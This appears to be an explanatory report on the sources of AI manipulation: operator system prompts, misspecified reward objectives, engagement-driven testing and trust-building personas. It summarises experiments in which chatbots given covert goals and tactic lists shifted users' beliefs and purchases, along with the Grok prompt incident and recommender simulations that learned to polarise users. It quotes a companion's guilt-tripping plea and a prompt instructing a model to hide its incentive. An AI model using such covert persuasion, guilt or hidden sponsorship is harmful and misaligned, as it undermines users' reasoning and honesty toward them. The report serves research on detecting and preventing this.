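# Sources of AI manipulation: developer intent, misspecified objectives, trust-building persuasion and engagement-driven design

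## What counts as manipulation by an AI system, and where can it come from?

An AI system manipulates its users when it influences them by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, usually without their full awareness. Most current concern is about chatbots, which run on large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. People ask chatbots for advice on money and health, and some treat one as a friend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Some people set out to manipulate others with AI, and some AI products have manipulative effects that nobody planned. A chatbot's developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the user talks to it. One company is often both developer and operator.

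The origin of manipulative behaviour is hard to pin down. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited popular AI companions, chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. When a user said it was time to log off, one chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers left open how such replies arise.

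The same twelve-word plea to stay could come from at least four sources. Someone at the company may have written an instruction to discourage goodbyes. The company may have trained the model on users' ratings, and users gave higher ratings to replies that made them feel wanted. A product team may have compared several versions and kept the one that held people longest, without looking closely at how it held them. Or the designers may have wanted only a warm character that users would trust and confide in, and such a character would plead with users to stay when they said goodbye.

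### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a user is filling in a housing application with a chatbot's help and wants to stop for the night. The chatbot could keep the user at the screen in several ways.

The chatbot could use rational persuasion by pointing out that the form is due at midnight and that two answers are missing. The user can check the deadline and is free not to finish the form. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence with a transparent goal that supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and that succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny.

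The chatbot deceives the user if it causes a false belief, for example by warning that closing the window will erase the draft when the draft is safely stored. If the app locks the draft until the user has chatted for ten more minutes, that is coercion, which narrows a person's options until only one is reasonable. A coerced person may still reason well about the bad choices they have. A nudge, such as opening the app on the unfinished form instead of the home screen, changes how the choices are laid out without removing any. The chatbot manipulates the user, in the sense of the working definition, if it replies that leaving now proves the user never cared about it. That reply is irrelevant to whether to finish the form tonight, and any effect it has comes through guilt.

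On most accounts, deception is a form of manipulation, and one of the most common, but manipulation does not require falsehood. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend from getting on a plane and tells them about recent crashes. Everything the person says is true, but it still distorts the friend's sense of the risk.

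People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, because it helps people reflect. They find placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, since it relies on diners not noticing, though they add that a good enough result may justify it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt serves that person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule, and the wording would not reveal which is the case.

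An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative either. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs give most smokers no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into three rough families: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure that stops short of coercion. On the trickery view, which covers much more than lying, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, and an emotion is faulty when it does not fit the situation. Fear fits smoking, but guilt does not fit closing an app, because the program will not be lonely afterward. The app's goodbye plea also counts as pressure, since it makes leaving socially uncomfortable. It fits the bypassing-reason view least well, because the user sees the plea and can think about it.

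The working definition covers all three. It is close to the one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), where manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements and is often, though not always, covert.

### Four axes, each of them contested

Definitions of manipulation made for people tend to assume that the manipulator has a motive, which is hard to apply to software. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger therefore split the concept into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers can examine separately.

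A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward, the number that training tries to maximise. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to do so, because it had too little data or training. It can also produce manipulative text without any incentive to influence anyone, for instance by copying what it found on the internet. The incentive axis is therefore a poor test of whether a particular reply was manipulative. But Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and designers can remove incentives, so the axis is useful for preventing manipulation.

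A system has intent, as they use the word, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent is too broad, because it would group a guilt trip that a system hit on once, while trying random replies during training, with a settled pattern of behaviour. But requiring intent makes the definition hard to apply, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it or how much of it would be enough. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation needs intent at all, and the working definition takes no side.

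Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. The goodbye plea fits neither category if the user notices the guilt trip and resents it, because the user has not assented but can still close the app. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though these tactics are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, answer that an open guilt trip is usually an attempt at manipulation by someone who failed to hide the strategy.

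Another reply is that only the purpose has to be hidden, not the influence itself. A companion app's user sees the plea but may not see the subscription revenue behind it. This reply works for the app but not for the teenager who nags for a new phone, whose purpose is obvious. The working definition includes the word "usually" because of these cases. Covertness is also hard to measure. Few people understand how chatbots work, so almost everything a chatbot does is covert in a weak sense, and asking users whether a system tried to change their minds may prompt them to say yes.

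Harm is hard to judge because the baseline for comparison is unclear. One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. But people's views shift all the time, often for the better, and someone has to decide which shifts count as harm. Some researchers avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it harms anyone. That definition would make a tutoring program manipulative for ordering exercises so that pupils learn more mathematics, even though helping them learn is its purpose.

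Akbulut and colleagues offer a more workable division between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A user who reads the plea, stays three more minutes and then leaves has suffered process harm but very little outcome harm. The distinction matters in law because the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

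### How a chatbot is made, and where influence gets in

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and influence on users can enter at every one of them.

The first is pre-training, in which the developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples, much of the material from the internet, until it is good at continuing text. The result is called a base model. People manipulate one another and write about it, so the training text includes seductions, sales scripts and tearful farewells. Developers filter their data, but manipulation is often too subtle for a filter to catch, and nobody would want to remove every novel that contains some. A base model can therefore produce a guilt trip when one fits the context, but pre-training alone does not explain why an app would do so regularly.

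The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, describes a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The choice of examples shapes how the chatbot behaves. If a companion company's examples show a character that sulks when users say goodbye, the model will learn to sulk. The people who choose those examples may think they are making the character more lively.

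Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system with scores instead of example answers. The system writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Since people cannot score millions of replies by hand, developers usually train a second model to predict what people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Manipulation can arise because a reply can please a rater without serving the rater's interests. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models may sound confident when they are wrong because an authoritative style wins approval from raters who miss the error. Ratings can come from ordinary users as well as paid staff. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later concluded that this had probably helped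 make ChatGPT more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear.

When the trained model goes into a product, the developer or operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and that the user normally does not see. Changing this prompt is the easiest way to change the model's behaviour. When OpenAI decided that its April update was too flattering, it first eased the problem with a new system prompt, and restoring the earlier model took about another day. An operator can also use the system prompt to make a chatbot plead with users to stay whenever they say goodbye. The instructions can be less direct. Akbulut and colleagues tested one system prompt that told a model to use specific manipulative tactics and another that gave it only a goal to pursue without the user's knowledge. A system prompt may also describe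 a personality and leave the model to work out what such a person would say. Other parts of the product matter too, such as memory of past conversations, which gives a chatbot more to appeal to.

The last possible source is live comparison tests, which the industry calls A/B tests. The company gives a candidate version to a small share of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test does not train the model, but the company uses the results to choose which version everyone else will get, and this can favour a manipulative version even if nobody was looking for one. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the standout candidate for OpenAI's April update was a version whose responses users preferred and which they were more likely to return to daily. Some of OpenAI's expert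 testers had felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Carroll and colleagues had raised a similar worry about recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed: repeated rounds of training, tuning and retraining can push these systems towards manipulative strategies over the long run, even if each round optimises only a short-term measure.

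### Four routes

Models learn manipulative tactics in pre-training. They usually come to use a tactic regularly through one of the four routes below, which correspond to the four explanations of the goodbye plea.

| Route | Who wants the influence | What selects for it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator intent | The company, or someone working for it | A person writes it into the system prompt or the fine-tuning examples | The tactic serves a recognisable business aim and fades when someone removes the instruction |
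| Misspecified objective | Possibly nobody | A reward that measures approval as a stand-in for being helpful | Flattery and false confidence, strongest where an honest answer would cost a good rating |
| Engagement-driven design | The company wants more use and may not want, or know of, the tactic | Comparison tests and targets for time spent or return visits | Pressure that clusters at the moments when users are about to leave |
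| Trust-building persuasion | Designers who want users to like the character, or anyone who later draws on that trust | Features that make users feel known and cared for | Users accept claims they would otherwise check, because of who seems to be making them |

The signs are only suggestive, and the plea itself would fit at least three of the rows, partly because the routes combine. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes Ani, an animated companion from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a possessive girlfriend character and cites xAI's own instructions for some of its traits. The written instructions produce a persona that invites attachment, which gives people a reason to keep paying for the subscription that includes Ani. OpenAI's April update combined two other routes. Users' ratings helped shape the model in training, and then users' preferences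 in a live test helped get it released.

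## How do companies and operators make an AI system manipulate on purpose?

An operator can make a chatbot steer its users by putting a few sentences in the system prompt. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, published the prompts they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-4o into a manipulative adviser. In the main prompt, they gave the model a specific incentive and told it to keep the incentive secret. They also told it to make the incentive "seem like the BEST choice, not just one option", and to write short, natural replies that suit the user's mood.

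### The means available

The simplest way is to give the model a covert goal. The operator names an aim, such as selling a subscription or winning support for a policy, and leaves the model to work out how to pursue it without the user knowing.

An operator who wants more control can add a list of tactics. Shen and colleagues used 17, including guilt, flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. At each turn, their software offered the model three of these, and the model could use one or none. Some of their prompts also included the user's age, income, personality scores and moral values, with an instruction to tailor the arguments to this profile and never mention having it.

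Developers can build the influence into the model itself through fine-tuning. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model on "golden" examples of well-placed advertisements until it blends them smoothly into its answers. The proposed examples are factual and carry disclaimers, but the same method would work without the disclaimers. The aim would be harder to find than one written in a prompt, because no sentence in the finished product would state it.

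A company can also write the manipulative message itself, as when an app shows the same prewritten plea to stay to anyone who tries to leave. Or it can take a sponsor's money and have the chatbot recommend the sponsor's product as if it had picked the product on merit.

Some people who use these means want only an outcome, such as a sale or a vote, and don't much mind how the model gets it. They might instruct it to recommend the premium plan. Others want manipulation in particular, perhaps because they expect honest argument to fail, and might instruct the model to make users feel guilty for declining the plan. Manipulation can even be intended for the user's own good. Shen and colleagues gave some participants an adviser with a benign hidden incentive, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, but still prompted the model to pursue it secretly with the same tactics.

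This distinction gives companies a possible defence, because a company that asked only for sales can truthfully say it never asked for manipulation. The strength of that defence depends on how models behave when they are given a goal but no instructions about tactics.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and the harmful incentive was to make the user more dependent on the chatbot.

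In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and the menu of tactics. The incentive was harmful in two of these and benign in the other two, and one version in each pair used the participant's profile. In the remaining two conditions, a neutral assistant laid out pros and cons, one with the profile and one without.

A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the belief it favoured. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, but that figure covers all six conditions and counts movement in either direction, so it does not measure manipulation. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 people, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found shifts of almost the same size.

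The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about covert goals. Every manipulative condition combined a hidden incentive with a list of tactics, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Some of the "harmful" beliefs are also reasonable. For example, it is not obviously a mistake to think that AI can offer emotional support.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a follow-up in which 488 people took advice from an adapted version of the same adviser. Some used an interface that named the adviser's tactics and hidden incentive during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the adviser's objective than the beliefs of people without the interface. Much of the influence seems to have depended on users not knowing what the adviser was doing.

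### A goal without a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents. The first tried to serve the user's interests, the second had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the tactics from that of the hidden objective. Participants worked through three hypothetical scenarios about either money or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to their agent.

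In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-objective agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had tactics. With the neutral agent, they switched in 28.3% of cases according to the paper's results section, but 35.8% according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden-objective agent, 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics and 12.8% with the neutral agent. Adding tactics therefore did not raise the rate of harmful choices in either set of scenarios. It did shift participants' ratings of the options further in the financial scenarios, but shifted them less in the emotional ones.

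The tactics also made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among participants who discussed money, none who used the neutral agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback, compared with 13.2% of those who used the hidden-objective agent and 28.9% of those who used the agent with tactics. Even so, more than three-quarters of the participants in every group described their agent as helpful.

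Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, and they worry about agents that nobody explicitly designed to manipulate. Their experiment supports the conclusion about harm better than the concern about unintended manipulation. The hidden-objective agent had instructions to influence people covertly, so its designers intended manipulation but didn't specify the techniques. The experiment shows that an operator doesn't need to know any psychology. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the neutral agent actively helped people. It moved them to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases, against about 5% for the other two agents, so part of the gap reflects good advice that the manipulated groups never got.

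In the largest experiment of this kind, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave a final view. They could then act on it, for example by donating to a campaign group or investing in the fund they had come to prefer. Some of these actions would cost them part of their bonus payment. The groups, funds and health supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that until the end.

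Each study had three arms:

- **Tactics arm.** Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- **Goal-only arm.** Gemini had only the covert goal, and its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Card arm.** Participants used no AI. They turned over cards with written arguments or reviews that favoured one side.

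Since the cards were one-sided too, the comparison shows what a conversation with a model adds to slanted information.

The researchers had another language model search the transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the model's judgments against human ratings. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses in the tactics arm and 8.8% in the goal-only arm.

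The tactics arm therefore had more than three times the goal-only arm's rate of manipulative responses. But on public policy, there was no significant difference between the two arms, which both changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. On finance, both AI arms were also better than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to invest their bonus. The tactics arm did better than the goal-only arm only in strengthening views that people already leaned towards.

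On health topics, however, the goal-only model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs, and only the tactics arm switched more people from one side to the other than the cards did, so explicit tactics can sometimes help. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made its conversation duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive there. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

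The extra manipulation may not have had a larger effect because some cues backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. A simpler explanation is that ordinary argument caused most of the belief change in both arms. The researchers counted any change of belief, including changes made for good reasons, so they call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

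The 8.8% figure still reflects human intent, because people set the goal in the goal-only arm and decided to hide it from the participants. Gemini chose the tactics without instruction. The result still weakens the defence of a company that asked only for an outcome, since a covert goal led to some manipulative replies even when Gemini was also told not to deceive.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the two AI arms as separate threats: a prompt deliberately written to manipulate, and a prompt that may look innocuous because it only states a goal. Google DeepMind's public account leans towards the deliberate kind. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) presents the research as a simulation of misuse and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has also added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to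 the dangerous capabilities it tracks in new models. But a business that puts a sales target in its system prompt probably does not think it is misusing the AI.

### The Grok prompt of May 2025

The clearest public case of someone rewriting a prompt to push a view involves Grok, xAI's chatbot on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

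xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change, said that the person had got around its review process for prompts, and promised extra checks. It also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can read them.

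xAI did not identify the person responsible, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* complained that the company's explanation left many questions unanswered. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February. 404 Media concluded that language models reflect the people who program them. Even if xAI's account is true, two unauthorised changes within about three months suggest that its controls were weak.

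Grok said that its prompt had asked it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports this but warns that Grok's account is unreliable, since chatbots often make things up, including about their own instructions.

Users did not know about the instruction, and the replies presented false claims as fact, but the manipulation was clumsy because the topic was so out of place that people noticed within hours. An instruction to raise it only in conversations about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. If xAI's account is right, somebody inside the company wanted to influence users but the company did not, which makes it hard to say whether the developer intended the manipulation, though users got the same replies either way.

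### Sponsored recommendations

Commercial motives are more common than political ones. To test what happens when an operator acts on them, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

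| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

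Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People picked sponsored books much more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made no significant difference without that instruction, and neither did the choice of model.

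The models chose their own tactics. They praised sponsored books glowingly and tied them to what the reader had said, while adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly in a sentence or two. They rarely made up facts. Tactics that played down the other books correlated most strongly with success, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary the tactics experimentally, so they cannot say that these tactics caused it. If such tactics do work, fact-checking would catch little of this, because a dull description of a good book can be accurate.

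Hiding the persuasion reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, mostly because the models toned down their tactics. That was still well above the rate for neutral descriptions, so an operator can give up some influence to lower the risk of discovery.

Participants who had a warning and saw "Sponsored" beside the promoted books chose them almost as often as those without the labels, and the small drop was not statistically significant. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reduced influence much more, though on beliefs rather than purchases. One difference is that a label reveals who paid, while that interface also pointed out the wording meant to sway the user. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. If so, disclosing a commercial purpose does not stop the influence from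 bypassing a person's judgement.

In the terms of the previous section, this is process harm with little outcome harm. At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, and when they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also mean that the choice hardly mattered, since the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books and most of the options were probably good.

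*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) summarises a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, after only a soft nudge from the operator. It also tests ways for users to protect themselves, and finds that briefly asking for the options in a table stops the sponsored recommendation in twelve models. A table gives every option a row, so it is harder for a model to leave out the cheaper flight.

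Advertising in chatbots became much more common in 2026. Microsoft had run advertisements in its Copilot assistant since 2023, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. The test covered American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans, and OpenAI later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private from advertisers. Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* describes labelled advertisements that appear below the answer and are excluded from conversations about health or politics.

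If that description is accurate, ChatGPT's advertisements resemble the placement conditions in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which barely changed what people chose. Payment alone does not make a labelled box under an answer manipulative.

Critics doubt that the separation will last. The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in 2024. It predicts that ChatGPT will follow Google, which first put advertisements beside its search results and later above them. It also objects to OpenAI's plan to target advertisements using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, although users can turn this off. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked how advertising fits with an assistant that people need to trust, but Google can wait because it already has a large advertising business.

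The sharpest dispute is over whether sponsors will influence the chatbot's answers. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) mentions reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content in their responses. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, ruled this out in January. The following month, a Super Bowl commercial from Anthropic, a rival developer, showed a chatbot promoting a dating site in its advice, and Altman called the commercial "clearly dishonest". The Irish Times' warning is a forecast based on OpenAI's finances and on how other platforms developed, and the newspaper cites no answer that a sponsor has changed. But users can't easily check OpenAI's promise, because a model's instructions can be hidden from them. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the instruction that made the difference was in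 a prompt that participants never saw.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to work out what a user wants over several turns, run an auction among advertisers and place the winning advertisement. The conversation can therefore affect which advertisement appears, even if the advertisement does not affect the answer. *Advertising in AI systems* describes how a developer could go further by having a language model classify the user's reaction to each advertisement as acceptance, neutrality or rejection, and using the result as a training reward. The developer would still want the sale, but nobody would have to decide how the model should get it.

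## Why can a badly specified objective reward influencing the user?

A company that runs a news feed may want to show people articles that are good for them. It cannot measure that, so it counts clicks and trains a recommender system to get as many as possible. Clicks are a reasonable stand-in, because people tend to click on what interests them. But whether a reader clicks also depends on their mood, opinions and habits, which the feed can change over time. Since all clicks count equally, the system can raise its reward either by finding articles that suit the reader or by changing the reader into someone who clicks more.

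The argument applies wherever designers reward a stand-in for the user's good, the stand-in depends on the user's state of mind, and the system's output affects that state. This includes both news feeds and chatbots that learn from users' ratings.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A feed can change who its readers are, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what each reader likes. Some shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm changes the data it receives by helping drivers avoid crashes, as intended. But a feed meant to predict readers' interests does not do its job better just by making those interests easier to predict.

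### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

Designers can check for this problem before they train anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which chart a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for other relevant factors. In a diagram of the news feed, an arrow runs directly from the choice of posts to clicks, because better posts get more clicks. Arrows also run from the posts to the reader's opinions and from those opinions to clicks.

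The system has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's opinions if it could alter its reward by using the posts to change those opinions, ignoring the posts' other effects. Let U be the reward, X the reader's opinions, and X_d the opinions the reader would hold if shown posts d. Let U(X_d) be the reward if the reader held opinions X_d and the posts had no other effect. The incentive exists if, for some d, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] under every strategy that maximises expected reward, given what the system can observe when it decides.

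Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when an unbroken chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. If the chain exists, at least some numbers that fit the diagram produce the incentive, and otherwise none do. Readers' opinions from before they opened the app also affect clicks, but no chain runs through them because the feed cannot change the past. The test requires only the arrows, which often follow from the system's design, but it does not measure how strong an incentive is.

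Influencing the user can earn reward even in a single exchange. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that people normally read a post before deciding whether to like it. A post can therefore earn a like by first making the reader more emotional, though longer interactions give more room for this.

An incentive to influence users does not guarantee that a system will learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if a training method would lead a system to act on it, given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system actually does. For a system to pursue the incentive, it has to produce the influencing behaviour at some point in training, users have to respond to it, and training has to credit the extra reward to the earlier action that caused it. Carroll and colleagues, in their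 work on defining manipulation, add that a system may have too little capacity to learn the strategy, or may settle on a different strategy that no small change would improve.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose testing whether a recommender is exploiting its influence by comparing it with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence. In practice, researchers can make this comparison only with simulated users.

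### How far ahead training looks

Suppose a feed can show either calm or provocative articles. Calm articles get 0.6 clicks per step, however long the feed shows them. Provocative articles put the reader off at first and get only 0.5, but they also change the reader, so they get 0.9 from the second step onwards.

| Steps counted | Clicks from calm articles | Clicks from provocative articles |
|---|---|---|
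| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

Provocative articles get 0.1 fewer clicks than calm ones at the first step but, by changing the reader, get 0.3 more at each later step. Which kind earns more reward depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Calm articles earn more only when the horizon is a single step.

Many training methods have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. If the feed runs indefinitely, provocation increases total discounted reward when 0.3γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.1, that is, when γ is above 0.25. The incentive therefore remains even if a click at the next step counts for only a third as much as a click now.

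Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a similar example in which a user called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but this makes him a believer, and it gains 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring strategy is to convert him. They also prove that, in simple cases where the system can change the user once and cannot reverse the change, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to make the change if it raises the average long-run reward above the best the system could get without it.

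Shorter horizons are not always safer, however. Suppose clickbait earns a reward of 0.7 at first but 0.4 afterwards, because readers stop trusting the headlines, while calm articles earn 0.6 at every step. Clickbait wins by 0.7 to 0.6 over one step but loses by 1.1 to 1.2 over two. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase the reward, but it also counts delayed losses.

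### The recommender simulations of 2020 to 2022

In the years just before ChatGPT appeared, several groups used simulated users to test whether recommender systems would learn to act on these incentives. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them and came back more often if they liked the top article. The recommender was trained to predict only the next click. The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, in which they trained 20 copies of the recommender side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate.

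Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate ones could not respond to the incentive. Although training rewarded each recommender only for its next prediction, selection favoured copies that had made their users more predictable. Companies select among versions in much the same way when they run live comparison tests.

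Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that planned ahead. It had 30 chances to show a user a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. They trained it with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Drawing on studies of social media, they modeled partisan users as more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the other side.

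With left-wing users, the recommender spent about a quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which now got more clicks than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to polarise them in the simulation.

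The polarising strategy earned about as much reward as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it produced the polarising strategy. They find this more worrying, because a safer strategy was available. The similar rewards also suggest that, in this case, a platform could have given up the influence with little loss.

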